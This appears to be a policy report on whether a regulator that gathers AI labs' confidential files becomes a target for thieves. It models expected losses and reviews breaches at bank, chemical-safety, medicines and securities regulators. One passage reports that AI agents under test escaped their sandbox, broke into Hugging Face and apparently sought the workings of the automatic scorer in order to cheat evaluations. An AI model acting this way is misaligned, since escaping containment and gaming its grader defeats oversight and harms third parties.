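(1/2)<sup>*n*</sup> / ((1/2)<sup>*n*</sup> + 1) = 1 / (2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1)

One roadmap lowers the probability that the method works from 1/2 to 1/3, so the thief might still think it worth trying. All five roadmaps together lower it to 1/33, or about 3%, and the thief can spend the money on something else.

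Three roadmaps bring the probability down to 1/9, so a thief who broke into three labs would have most of what the overseer's files could reveal about this method. The calculation also assumes that the labs failed independently. If all five followed the same faulty recipe from a published paper, their failures would be little more evidence than a single failure, and the thief might give up on a method that works.

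People disagree about how long research secrets last. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) claims that news of improvements seems to leak quickly, and that other researchers have reproduced breakthroughs from very little information. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that staff who change jobs take their general expertise with them, even if their contracts forbid them to disclose particular secrets. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) allows that a lab may keep some innovations to itself because they depend on private data or suit only its own combination of models and hardware. The failures in the example would probably stay secret longer than a success, because a lab that abandons a method has no product for rivals to study.

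### Would a thief do better to rob a lab?

Overseers may not be such attractive targets, mainly because a lab has its weights, code and research records, and an overseer usually has none of them. RAND calls the weights a lab's "crown jewels". To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture, and might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

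The objection is right about thieves who want a model. It is weaker for thieves with other aims.

| Thief's aim | What a lab has | What an overseer has | Richer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a model | Weights, code and architecture | Usually just a connection for testing | The lab |
| Guiding a research programme | Detailed records of its own methods | Brief accounts of what every lab has tried | The lab for how to do something, the overseer for what to try |
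| Planning an attack | Full details of its own network | Security descriptions and incident reports from every lab | The overseer for choosing a victim, the lab for the details |
| Forecasting a rival's strategy | Its complete plans | Roadmaps from every lab | The lab for one rival, the overseer for the whole industry |

A thief may have more than one of these aims. For example, someone who wants weights might steal the overseer's files first to find out which lab is easiest to break into. Delaney and Acharya argue that a foreign state could reach the frontier only by stealing models while they are still internal, instead of waiting months for their release. From roadmaps and early test results, a thief could learn which lab has a model worth stealing and how long they have to steal it.

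A lab holds more detail about its own research than a regulator would. Delaney and Acharya report that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. An overseer that mainly tests models wouldn't normally have that. RAND thinks a model's architecture is harder to protect than its weights, because it is much less information, more staff need to know it, and an engineer can leave with it in their head. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that labs and governments have probably neglected protecting research secrets more than protecting weights. So a spy who wants to know how one lab does something may find it easier to recruit someone who works there.

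An overseer's connection to a model could also be worth stealing. In July 2025 an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to Delaney and Acharya. The department wasn't overseeing xAI's models, but the leak shows that a government employee can expose unreleased models without holding their weights. With access like this, a thief could ask a model many questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

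The thief would probably recover only part of the original model's abilities. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives some reasons. Imitating a model's behaviour works badly on long tasks, and the most useful training material would be the model's intermediate reasoning rather than its final answers. Labs also slow connections when they detect someone extracting answers automatically.

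If an overseer kept copies of the weights, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow, a spy could steal the models from it as well. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes finding an extra copy in a less secure place. Unless the overseer guarded its copies at least as well as the labs guard theirs, it would be a better target than the labs for stealing models, and a spy could take every lab's models in one break-in.

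### Who the thieves might be

A foreign intelligence service could use every kind of document in the files and combine them with what it already knows. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources, with the best-funded state operations at the top. Even the most advanced states rarely carry out such operations, because they are complicated and risky. A central collection would appeal to them more because one operation might replace five separate ones. But a state that wanted to run the models would still have to break into the labs unless the regulator had the weights.

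Criminals mostly want money, and they don't have to understand a document to profit from it. After the Mercor breach, the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data and posted samples on its website, Nolan reported. A gang that stole an overseer's files could threaten every lab at once without comparing any of them, so having the files in one place is enough to attract it. The gang could also sell the prompts that beat safeguards, or use stolen release dates to trade shares. It would have little use for the five failed research projects unless it found a buyer for them.

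The thief might be an AI system. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

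In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents had broken in to get the answers to the test. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, two independent groups that investigated the incident, METR and Redwood Research, later concluded that the agents' main purpose seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked. An overseer also holds test questions, answers and scoring software, so the systems it tests might try to break into its files. These agents attacked a private company, and the incident is not evidence that they would have attacked a regulator. Still, an overseer that runs agents on its own computers should probably keep its scoring software somewhere else.

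The incident also shows how much labs sometimes publish. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the independent one is 91, according to Fortune (2026). A thief who stole a regulator's report on the same break-in might not learn much more from it than from these two.

Rival labs have less reason to break into a regulator's files. They would risk prosecution, and they can legally hire each other's staff and study each other's products. But if someone else stole the files and published them, rivals would find it hard not to read them.

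### Would leaks speed up competition?

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that leaks could make AI developers race harder. It discusses chips that would report how a developer uses them, so that a government could check whether the developer was following the rules. If these reports leaked, developers might learn about their rivals' breakthroughs and use them. A developer that learned it had little or no lead might also speed up.

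O'Gara and colleagues argue that even without a leak, a developer that feared one might hurry to stay ahead of whatever its rivals could learn. They warn that developers might then pay less attention to safety, which would make it more likely that one of them releases a dangerous model.

The argument applies at least as well to a regulator's files, because roadmaps state plans that a spy could only infer from a chip's records. Suppose leaked roadmaps show two labs planning to release similar models in June. Either lab might move its release up to May, and cutting testing would be an obvious way to save the time.

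But better information can also slow a race. A lab that wrongly believed its rival was about to overtake it would have less reason to rush after reading the rival's roadmap. O'Gara and colleagues themselves say that developers may feel less pressure to race if they have reliable evidence that others are following the rules. Their argument about leaks is also based on reasoning about incentives, and they don't measure how labs behaved after a leak. If research already spreads through staff and imitation, labs presumably expect to lose some secrets anyway, so an overseer might not add much to their fear of leaks.

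Fear of leaks might also lead labs to tell the overseer less, even if nobody ever steals anything. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) accepts that companies have legitimate concerns that information they are forced to disclose to a regulator will leak to competitors. Thurnherr warns that if an institute mishandles what companies share, they may withhold information they aren't legally required to provide.

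## How much does a regulator add to the expected loss from theft?

A simple model can show roughly whether the labs' fear of leaks is in proportion to the risk. It estimates expected loss, which is the chance of a theft multiplied by the harm it would do. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them.

### The formula

Suppose that *n* labs each give a copy of their file to one regulator. In a given year, thieves break into each lab with probability *p* and into the regulator with probability *q*. Break-ins are independent of each other, and a thief who gets in takes everything. Each file is worth *v*. A thief with all *n* files gains an extra *S* by comparing them, for example by noticing a research method that every lab has abandoned. In this model, a thief with fewer than *n* files gains nothing extra, which is a simplification, because three files out of five can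 reveal most of what all five would.

Without a regulator, thieves get any particular file with probability *p*, and get all of them with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. The expected loss from the files is:

*n*·*p*·*v* + *S*·*p*<sup>*n*</sup>

With a regulator, a file stays secret only if thieves fail at both the lab and the regulator, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). They therefore get the file with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *p* + *q*(1 − *p*). They get every file if they break into the regulator, or if they fail there but break into every lab. The expected loss becomes:

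*n*·*v*·[*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)] + *S*·[*q* + (1 − *q*)·*p*<sup>*n*</sup>]

Subtracting the old loss from the new one leaves what the regulator adds:

*n*·*q*·(1 − *p*)·*v* + *S*·*q*·(1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>)

The first term is the expected loss added by duplication. Each of the *n* files has a second copy that thieves can steal with probability *q*, but that theft does extra harm only if they haven't already taken the original, so the term includes a factor of (1 − *p*). The second term is the expected loss added by letting a thief compare the files. It is close to *S*·*q* because thieves would hardly ever have robbed every lab separately.

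The first term is the same whether or not the files are kept together. If the regulator split them among five buildings, each as likely to be broken into as a single building holding them all, thieves would steal the same number of files on average. Keeping the files together makes thefts rarer but larger, and *S* is the extra loss from the larger thefts.

### Five labs and one regulator

In a hypothetical example, five labs each have a 10% chance of a break-in, and a regulator has a 5% chance. Each file is worth 1, and the comparison is worth 5.

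| | Without a regulator | With a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that thieves get a particular file | 10% | 14.5% |
| Chance that thieves get all five | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 20 |
| Expected loss from the files | About 0.50 | About 0.975 |

The second copies account for 0.225 of the added 0.475, and the comparison accounts for the other 0.25. The chance of losing everything rises by a factor of about 5,000, while the expected loss roughly doubles. An opponent and a supporter of central oversight could therefore each quote an accurate figure from this table and seem to be describing different policies.

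### Is the regulator the richer target?

Let *V* be the value of everything a thief could take from one lab, from its file to its model weights. The regulator holds more than one lab only if:

*n*·*v* + *S* > *V*

When *V* is 20, the regulator's holdings are worth 5 + 5 = 10, half as much as a single lab's, so the regulator is not the richer target. With the other values unchanged, it would become the richer target if the comparison were worth more than 15, if each file were worth more than 3, if more than 15 labs filed, or if everything at a lab were worth less than 10. The most likely way for the regulator to become the richer target is by keeping copies of the weights. If it held everything the labs have, its store would be worth 5 × 20 + 5 = 105.

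A thief also cares how hard each place is to rob. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, calculate the expected profit from a theft as the chance of success times the loot, minus the chance of conviction times the penalty. Suppose that *p* and *q* are the chances that a single attempt succeeds, and that the penalties are the same. An attempt on a lab is then worth 0.10 × 20 = 2 to the thief, and an attempt on the regulator 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A thief would prefer the regulator only if it were more than twice as easy to break into as a lab. If the regulator held everything, an attempt on it would be worth 5.25, and a thief would prefer it despite it being twice as hard to rob.

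There is some evidence that real attackers avoid difficult work. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams tested their theory on two million attack signatures and found that mass attackers mostly use flaws that are easy to exploit and are slow to build tools for new ones. This applies less to a state that has picked out one target. Schechter and Smith's thieves are outsiders who want money, whereas a foreign intelligence service may not care much about a fine. It may also want the comparison between labs so much that *V* is irrelevant to it.

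The added loss in the formula is above zero whatever *V* is, so the regulator raises the expected loss from theft even if it isn't the more valuable target.

### The break-even

*V* matters more for working out how much good the regulator would have to do to offset the risk it adds. A break-in at a lab causes a loss of 20, so the five labs' expected loss is 5 × 0.10 × 20 = 10 a year, and the regulator's 0.475 adds less than 5% to it. Lowering every lab's breach probability by one percentage point would reduce the expected loss by about 1 a year. Oversight that lowered each lab's breach probability from 10% to about 9.5% would therefore offset the added risk, even if fewer thefts were its only benefit.

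| Version of the example | Loss the regulator adds | Lab breach probability at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.475 | 9.5% |
| Regulator as easy to rob as a lab (*q* = 10%) | 0.95 | 9.0% |
| Comparison worth ten times as much (*S* = 50) | 2.7 | 7.3% |
| Regulator holds everything the labs hold (*v* = 20) | 4.75 | 5.0% |

If the regulator held the weights, it would have to halve the number of break-ins at labs just to offset the risk it had created.

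The low break-even in the first row depends on the regulator improving the protection of things it doesn't hold. If the files were all that labs had to lose, the expected loss before oversight would be 0.50. The regulator's own store would add 0.05 × 10 = 0.50, so oversight would have to stop practically every theft from the labs to break even.

A reduction of half a percentage point may also be harder to achieve than it sounds. The regulator would have to prevent about one in twenty of the break-ins that would otherwise succeed at every lab, and a regulator that only tests models for dangerous abilities has no obvious way to do that.

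### The least protected copy

The break-even treats the regulator's security as given, but somebody has to pay for it. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) analyses security that depends on several people's efforts. One example is a city wall of uneven height, where the chance of a successful defence depends on the lowest part. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. A secret with two copies is similar, because a thief needs only one.

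In Varian's model, each party chooses its level of effort by comparing its own benefit with its own cost. No party gains by making more effort than the party making the least, so the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of security for everyone. That party could well be the regulator, because a lab might lose its lead if its roadmap leaked, whereas the regulator would mainly suffer embarrassment. Spending more to guard the lab's own copy of the roadmap would then not make the roadmap much safer, although the lab would still need good security for its weights.

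Varian also finds that security gets worse as more parties join if some are less willing to put in effort than others, because security depends on the least willing one. If the parties are identical, their number makes no difference.

In the formula, thieves may try both the lab and the regulator, so a file held by both is less safe than either copy would be alone. The saying that a secret is only as safe as its least protected copy therefore understates the risk. It would be exactly true if thieves always went only to the easiest place, and a regulator better guarded than the labs would then add no risk. The risk rises most for the most careful labs. If the regulator's own risk of theft is 5%, the risk to the file of a lab that had cut its own risk to 2% would more than triple, to 6.9%, while the risk for a careless lab at 20% would rise only to 24%.

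*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) treats the thief as a strategist with a limited budget. It finds that the defender should guard every weak point equally, while the attacker should spend everything on one point chosen at random. The defender does as badly as if the attacker's budget had been multiplied by the number of weak points. A defender with four times the attacker's budget protects a secret that has one copy 87.5% of the time, but a secret that has two copies only 75% of the time. The defender would have to double its spending to get back to 87.5%.

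*Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 Microsoft technical report, argues that weakest-link reasoning predicts far more harm than internet users suffer. Someone who attacks a million people has to make a profit on average, and most weak points aren't worth the cost of finding them. This argument is convincing for mass fraud, but a spy choosing between five labs and a regulator has only six targets and can study each one carefully.

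Varian's remedy is a legal standard of care. If security fails, a party pays for the other's losses only if it fell below the standard. A law could set such a standard for a regulator's systems, but the threat of liability would probably work less well on a government department than on a company, because taxpayers would pay the damages.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* explains a model by the economists Gordon and Loeb of how much an organisation should spend on protection. For a wide range of assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best amount is at most about 37% of the loss the organisation would otherwise expect. If the regulator's store were worth 10 and had a 50% chance of being broken into without extra protection, the expected loss would be 5 and the regulator should spend at most about 1.8. But if it counted only its own embarrassment, valued at 1, it would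 spend at most about 0.18.

### When the assumptions fail

The model holds *q* fixed however much the regulator collects, but a more valuable store should attract more thieves. If it drew a second attempt each year, as likely to succeed as the first, *q* would rise from 5% to 9.75% and the added loss from 0.475 to about 0.93. The rise could also be sudden. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up as long as the defender has more to gain relative to its costs. Once the attacker has more to gain relative to its own costs, it keeps trying even when the defender does all it can. Adding one more lab's file could be enough to cause that switch.

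However, the added loss depends on whether attacks on the regulator replace attacks on labs. If a spy agency has only a few teams skilled enough for this work and sends one to the regulator instead of a lab, the expected harm from that attempt falls from 2 to 0.5. An attack that would not otherwise have happened adds its full expected harm.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because organisations share software. On 19 March 2026 hackers got into the European Commission's cloud accounts, and CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, concluded that they got in through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) links that break-in to the same campaign as the one at Mercor, which supplies training data to several labs. So within weeks one group's work had exposed both the Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, and a supplier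 to the labs. The Commission's cloud accounts hosted its public websites, and officials said its internal systems were unaffected, according to BeyondMachines (2026). None of these reports indicates that the hackers took documents about AI labs.

Labs also share weak points with each other. In May 2026 OpenAI and the French developer Mistral reported that an attack on TanStack, a common software library, had affected them. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had compromised its intellectual property, and Mistral (2026) found that the attack had reached a developer's device but not the company's infrastructure. Nolan recounts a far more damaging case from 2023, in which a criminal gang used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, to breach hundreds of organisations at once, including government agencies and banks.

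Shared suppliers make the theft of all five labs' files more likely, but they can reduce the amount the regulator adds to the expected loss. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a flaw in shared software exposes all five labs and the regulator together, while the overall chance of a break-in stays at 10% for each lab and 5% for the regulator. Without a regulator, the expected loss rises from 0.50 to 0.60, because thieves can use the flaw to take all five files from the labs at once. The amount the regulator adds falls from 0.475 to about 0.29, because a thief who robs the regulator sometimes already has the files.

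The break-ins could also be linked because a thief could use security descriptions stolen from the regulator to get into the labs. If a theft from the regulator raised each lab's chance of a break-in that year from 10% to 20%, this link would add another 0.05 × 5 × 0.10 × 19, or 0.475, to the expected loss. The last factor is 19 rather than 20 because the thief already has the regulator's file. The extra 0.475 would double the regulator's added loss, so security descriptions may deserve much stricter protection than the rest of the file.

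The value of the regulator's store also depends on how long it keeps files and how fast they lose value. Suppose each lab files once a year and the regulator never deletes anything. If a file loses half its value every year, one lab's files together approach twice the value of a new file (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). The regulator's store then approaches 15, still below the 20 at one lab. If a file loses only a tenth of its value each year, which may be more realistic for descriptions of buildings and networks, one lab's files approach 10 times the value of a new file and the regulator's store approaches 55. That is more than a lab would have even if it kept all its own old files. If the regulator deleted each file when the next one arrived, its store would stay at 10.

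Finally, the model treats a theft as a single event that everyone knows about. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers break-ins that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Intruders in the espionage cases had gone unnoticed for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all cases. Intruders using one backdoor stayed for nearly 400 days. By then, an organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days can't tell how they got in or reconstruct everything they did. In 48% of investigations, someone other than the victim found the first evidence.

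A spy who spends four months inside a regulator's systems can read whatever the labs send during that time, and the labs won't know to change their alarms or repair a fault. If quick action by the labs could prevent half the harm, a regulator that noticed every theft at once would add about 0.24 to the expected loss instead of 0.475. A thief who goes unnoticed can also keep using the same flaw against other victims. Schechter and Smith calculate that a flaw in widely used software is worth the profit from one theft divided by the chance that each use gives the flaw away, so halving that chance doubles what the flaw is worth.

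### The missing measurements

The closest thing to a measurement of *p* and *q* is in the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which uses records of more than 150,000 security incidents. It estimates the chance of at least one incident in a year at 8.4% for a typical organisation in the information sector and 10.9% for one in the public sector. Replacing 10% and 5% with those figures would raise the expected loss from the files from 0.42 to about 1.46, and oversight would have to lower each lab's breach probability by about one percentage point to break even.

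Those figures are a poor guide to espionage against AI labs or their regulators. They cover incidents of every kind, including ransomware and accidental disclosure, and only those that became public. The public sector's figure may be higher partly because government bodies have stricter duties to disclose. The institute also calculates its probabilities only from organisations in its incident records, which raises the figures, while the omission of undetected thefts lowers them. A spy's chance of success against a well-guarded lab could be far from 8.4% in either direction.

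Nobody has measured *v*, *S* or *V*, or how much a theft from a regulator would help a thief get into a lab. Nobody knows how much more often thieves would attack a regulator as its collection grew, either. A single number for each value may not be enough, because a prompt that defeats a safeguard could sell for very little and still help someone do enormous harm. The richer-target test should use what a thief would gain, and the break-even calculation should use what everyone else would lose.

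To break even, each lab's breach probability has to fall by roughly *q*·[(1 − *p*)·*v* + *S*/*n*]/*V*. This depends on the sizes of *v* and *S* relative to *V*, so nobody has to put a price on a file. A lab's security staff could say whether losing everything (*V*) would be five times as bad as losing the file (*v*), or a hundred times. *S* is harder to estimate, since no lab has seen the other labs' files.

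## What happened when other regulators gathered an industry's secrets?

Thieves have broken into several regulators that hold an industry's confidential documents. News reports often count every document the thieves could have reached as stolen, which can make the loss look bigger than anyone has shown it to be.

### Bank supervisors' email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervises national banks. In September 2024 it oversaw 1,040 banks holding 66% of US bank assets, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2025). Its examiners judge whether a bank is financially sound and its computers are secure, so they learn about weaknesses that the bank would keep from its competitors.

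The intruders read the OCC's email through a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person. This one had administrator rights that gave access to other people's mailboxes. It did not have multi-factor authentication, according to Osterman Research's *Identity security weaknesses at The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), so logging in did not require a second check such as a code sent to a phone.

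The hackers had access to more than 100 email accounts at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and about 150,000 emails. Tech Monitor, citing a Bloomberg report, says the account holders included senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors. Some of the emails contained banks' cybersecurity assessments and National Security Letters, according to The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns*. The FBI uses these letters, usually in secret, to demand records in national security investigations, so the accounts held some of the government's secrets as well as the banks'.

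Published accounts disagree by a year about when the OCC break-in began. Osterman Research dates it to May 2023 and Tech Monitor to June 2023, but WBK's *OCC Reports Major Cybersecurity Breach to Congress* gives May 2024, and Doyle (2025), in *OCC Reports Major Security Breach Involving Sensitive Emails*, also gives 2024. The earlier dates are more likely. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reports that the hackers spied on the accounts for more than a year, but the OCC shut them out in February 2025, only nine months after May 2024. A mid-2023 start would have given them about 20 months of access, roughly five times the median for the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025.

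The OCC learned of the break-in from a Microsoft security team, which warned it on 11 February 2025 that the service account was interacting unusually with staff mailboxes and that the logins came through a commercial service that hides a user's location. The OCC disabled the account the next day.

The OCC's public account of the damage then changed substantially in six weeks. On 26 February the OCC (2025) announced that it had found "a limited number of affected email accounts" and no sign of impact on the financial sector. On 8 April it told Congress that the break-in was a major incident and that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. It wrote to the banks' chief executives on 14 April, two months after confirming the break-in. The Paypers reports that several banks did not know the full extent of the breach until the press coverage that month.

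The OCC requires banks to report serious computer incidents to their regulator within 36 hours. The rule covers disruption to a bank's operations, so the comparison isn't exact, but a bank that took two months to explain a break-in to its regulator would probably be in trouble.

The OCC confirmed in its letter to the chief executives that the intruders had accessed information that banks had supplied for supervision and the OCC's own non-public information. CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a ‘major’ cybersecurity incident* calls this theft, while the OCC calls it unauthorised access. The distinction matters less for email than for most records, because anyone who can open a message can copy it.

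When the OCC sent the letter, it also did not yet know whether the emails contained data about the banks' customers. A contractor was checking whether any of the material had appeared on the dark web, where criminals sell stolen data. Mandiant and another firm, CrowdStrike, had found no sign that the intruders had moved from the email system into the rest of the OCC's network, but they were still examining BankNet and the file-transfer system, which many banks use to send documents to the OCC.

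None of these accounts describes a bank losing money, or suffering its own break-in, because of what was in the emails. This isn't very reassuring, since a spy who used a cybersecurity assessment to choose which bank to attack would have no reason to say so, and the bank might never find out how the spy chose it.

Two of the country's biggest banks, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY), chose to stop sending information to the OCC electronically, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by Bloomberg Law. They were worried about risks to their own networks as well as their documents. Both remained under supervision, because banks have to open their books to examiners, and the OCC told banks that its examiners would help them find secure ways to hand over what it had asked for.

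The OCC promised to tell each bank if the intruders had accessed information about it. It also promised all the banks a list of the email domains that appeared in the compromised messages, so that they could check what they had sent during the break-in. A bank might have to work out from its own sent mail what information had been exposed.

Rodney Hood, then the OCC's acting head, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any missed internal warnings. The agency reset every login in its Microsoft system, tightened its settings and increased supervision of its email contractor.

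Outsiders have had little chance to check whether this was enough. The Treasury's inspector general, who audits the OCC, had several reviews of the agency under way in 2026, including one of its crisis readiness and one of its staff's purchase cards. CIGFO's *Annual Report of the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight* (2026) does not list a review of the email breach among them. The inspector general's office did hire an accounting firm to audit the security of the Treasury's unclassified systems for the year to March 2025, which includes the last ten months of the break-in. The firm rated the security programme ineffective and made 12 recommendations (Treasury OIG, 2026). The full audit is restricted, so the public cannot tell whether the OCC's email was among the problems.

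The Federal Reserve also supervises banks, and its inspector general found a weakness that could make a similar theft worse. Examiners record their work on the largest banks in a system called OASIS, and CIGFO reports that many of them could see more than their assignments seemed to require. A thief who took over one examiner's account might be able to read about banks that the examiner had never visited.

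### Chemical plants' security plans

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which chemical plants used to comply with anti-terrorism rules. A plant first reported which dangerous chemicals it kept and how much of each. If the government judged it high-risk, the plant also had to submit an assessment of its weak points and a plan describing its barriers, guards, alarms and computer security. Many plants also submitted the names of people with access to sensitive areas, for checking against a terrorist watchlist.

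Intruders were active in the system from 23 to 26 January 2024. They got in through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. On 19 January, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in these devices. The intruders installed a program that let them send commands to the device, and they used it several times over two days.

CISA told the companies in June 2024 that it had found no evidence that the intruders took data or got beyond the device. It had encrypted the plants' documents and stored the keys out of reach of this kind of access. It still warned that the intruders might have had access to the plans, the assessments and the names. The break-in is confirmed, but it shouldn't be included in a count of stolen files because there is no confirmation that any were taken.

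No attack on a chemical plant has been publicly linked to the intrusion. CISA asked account holders to change any password they had also used elsewhere. It had never collected contact details for most of the people whose names the plants had sent for checking, so it asked the plants to notify those people.

The companies could not withdraw their cooperation, because Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023 and plants no longer had to submit anything. Six months later, CISA still held their old security plans, most of which were probably still accurate enough to help an attacker. A law that creates such a collection could also specify what happens to the documents if it expires.

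### Vaccine documents

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union. Companies seeking approval give the agency detailed evidence about their trials and manufacturing, including much that they would not show a rival. In late 2020 the agency was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines.

On 9 December 2020 the EMA announced a cyberattack in a statement of a few lines, but did not say how long the intruders had had access. The same day, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that someone had accessed documents from their vaccine submission on an EMA server. Moderna made a similar announcement five days later. The EMA's investigation found that the intruders had targeted COVID-19 documents in a single computer application.

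Documents were certainly stolen in this case. Some appeared online, and the EMA confirmed in January 2021 that they came from the attack. They included emails from November in which officials discussed the vaccine assessments. The EMA warned that the thieves had altered some of these emails before publishing them, in a way that could damage trust in vaccines.

The *BMJ*, a medical journal that received copies, reported that EMA officials had worried about the quality of early commercial batches of the Pfizer vaccine, which contained less intact mRNA (the active ingredient) than the batches used in trials. Such questions are a normal part of an assessment, and the agency recommended the vaccine on 21 December after receiving more evidence. But someone who read only the November emails would have known about the officials' doubts and not about the later evidence that addressed them.

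The known harm was to public trust. There is no public evidence that a rival used the documents to copy a vaccine. As with the American study of electricity substations, some of the most sensitive material was the regulator's own work. The forgeries were also harder to expose because the originals were secret, so the public could not compare the two.

The agency kept to its timetable, and the companies continued to cooperate, since they had little choice if they wanted to sell their vaccines in Europe that winter.

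### Unpublished company results

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs EDGAR, the system through which American companies publish their financial results. A company can send EDGAR a test filing to check that the system will accept the real one. In 2016 some of these tests contained genuine results that the companies had not yet announced.

Hackers found a flaw in the part of EDGAR that handled test filings. In January 2019 the SEC alleged that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, took the files and passed them to traders. From May to October 2016 the traders allegedly bought and sold shares ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

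According to American prosecutors, a company's test filing reached EDGAR at 3:32 pm on 19 May 2016, and the hackers had it six minutes later. Between 3:42 and 3:59 a trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. At 4:02 the company announced good results, and the trader made more than $270,000 by selling the shares over the next day. Deleting such files every night would not have prevented this theft, because the results became public only half an hour after the filing arrived.

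The SEC fixed the flaw in 2016 but did not learn until August 2017 that someone might have traded on the stolen information. Jay Clayton, who had become the SEC's chairman that May and now leads the Super Intelligence Force, announced the breach in September. The SEC's inspector general later found that EDGAR's governance was inadequate for a system of its importance.

The SEC also accuses Ieremenko of earlier hacking newswires, the private firms that send out companies' press releases. It said the scheme had made more than $100 million for traders. Newswires, like regulators, hold unpublished news from many companies, so a firm that worries about sharing secrets with a regulator may already be sharing them with a supplier that is just as attractive to thieves.

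The law requires companies to file their results, but they could leave the real figures out of their test filings. The breach also gave brokers and exchanges an argument against another database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records orders in the American stock and options markets. The SEC refused to postpone it in November 2017, but in March 2020 allowed the exchanges to leave out investors' Social Security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. The SEC could still follow trades, and a thief would get less information useful for impersonating investors.

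### How Europe changed a collection before it began

Europe had a similar argument over a central list of software flaws before the list existed. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, from baby monitors to operating systems. Under the European Commission's draft of September 2022, manufacturers who learned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in their products would have had 24 hours to tell ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Fixing a flaw can take weeks, so ENISA would have held a constantly updated list of unfixed flaws, much like the US Treasury's new clearinghouse.

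In October 2023, more than 50 security specialists objected in an open letter. They warned that dozens of government agencies would be able to see unrepaired flaws and that the information would attract hostile states. They also feared that European governments might use the flaws to spy, and that companies would become less willing to work with outside researchers. They wanted manufacturers to report a flaw only after a fix was available.

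Supporters of early reporting could fairly argue that at least one attacker already knows about each flaw on such a list, so withholding any one flaw from the authorities mainly keeps it from defenders. But an attacker who has found one flaw usually doesn't know about the others, and a thief who copied the list would learn about all of them.

National governments wanted the reports to go to their own response teams, which help organisations deal with cyberattacks, while the European Parliament preferred ENISA. The final Act, in force since December 2024, gives a role to both. It keeps the 24-hour deadline but spreads the information over three reports:

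- Within 24 hours, the manufacturer sends an early warning that someone is exploiting a flaw.
- Within 72 hours, it describes the product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and anything users can do to protect themselves. It also says how sensitive it considers the information.
- Within 14 days of a fix becoming available, it sends a final report with a fuller description of the flaw and its effects, and whatever it knows about the attacker.

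The most detailed report is therefore due when users can already protect themselves. Someone who stole the earlier reports would learn where to look for a flaw, which is valuable, but not necessarily how to exploit it.

Manufacturers send all three through a shared platform that ENISA runs. Each report goes to the response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team then passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is on sale. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish team may receive a large share of the reports first.

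In exceptional circumstances, the national team can delay sending a report to other national teams, particularly if the manufacturer asks it to. It needs a justified cybersecurity reason, such as a researcher and a manufacturer still coordinating their announcement of the flaw, and the delay can last only as long as strictly necessary. It must tell ENISA at once why it is waiting and when it expects to share the report. ENISA still has the details during the delay.

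A stricter exception keeps the details from ENISA as well. The manufacturer has to indicate that one of three conditions applies:

- Attackers have exploited the flaw only in the country that received the report, as far as anyone knows.
- Sharing the report would harm that country's essential interests.
- Sharing it would itself create an imminent and high cybersecurity risk.

ENISA then learns only that a report exists, what product it concerns, the general nature of the attack, and that someone has cited security reasons for withholding the rest. If these details suggest a danger to the whole EU market, ENISA can recommend that the national team share the full report.

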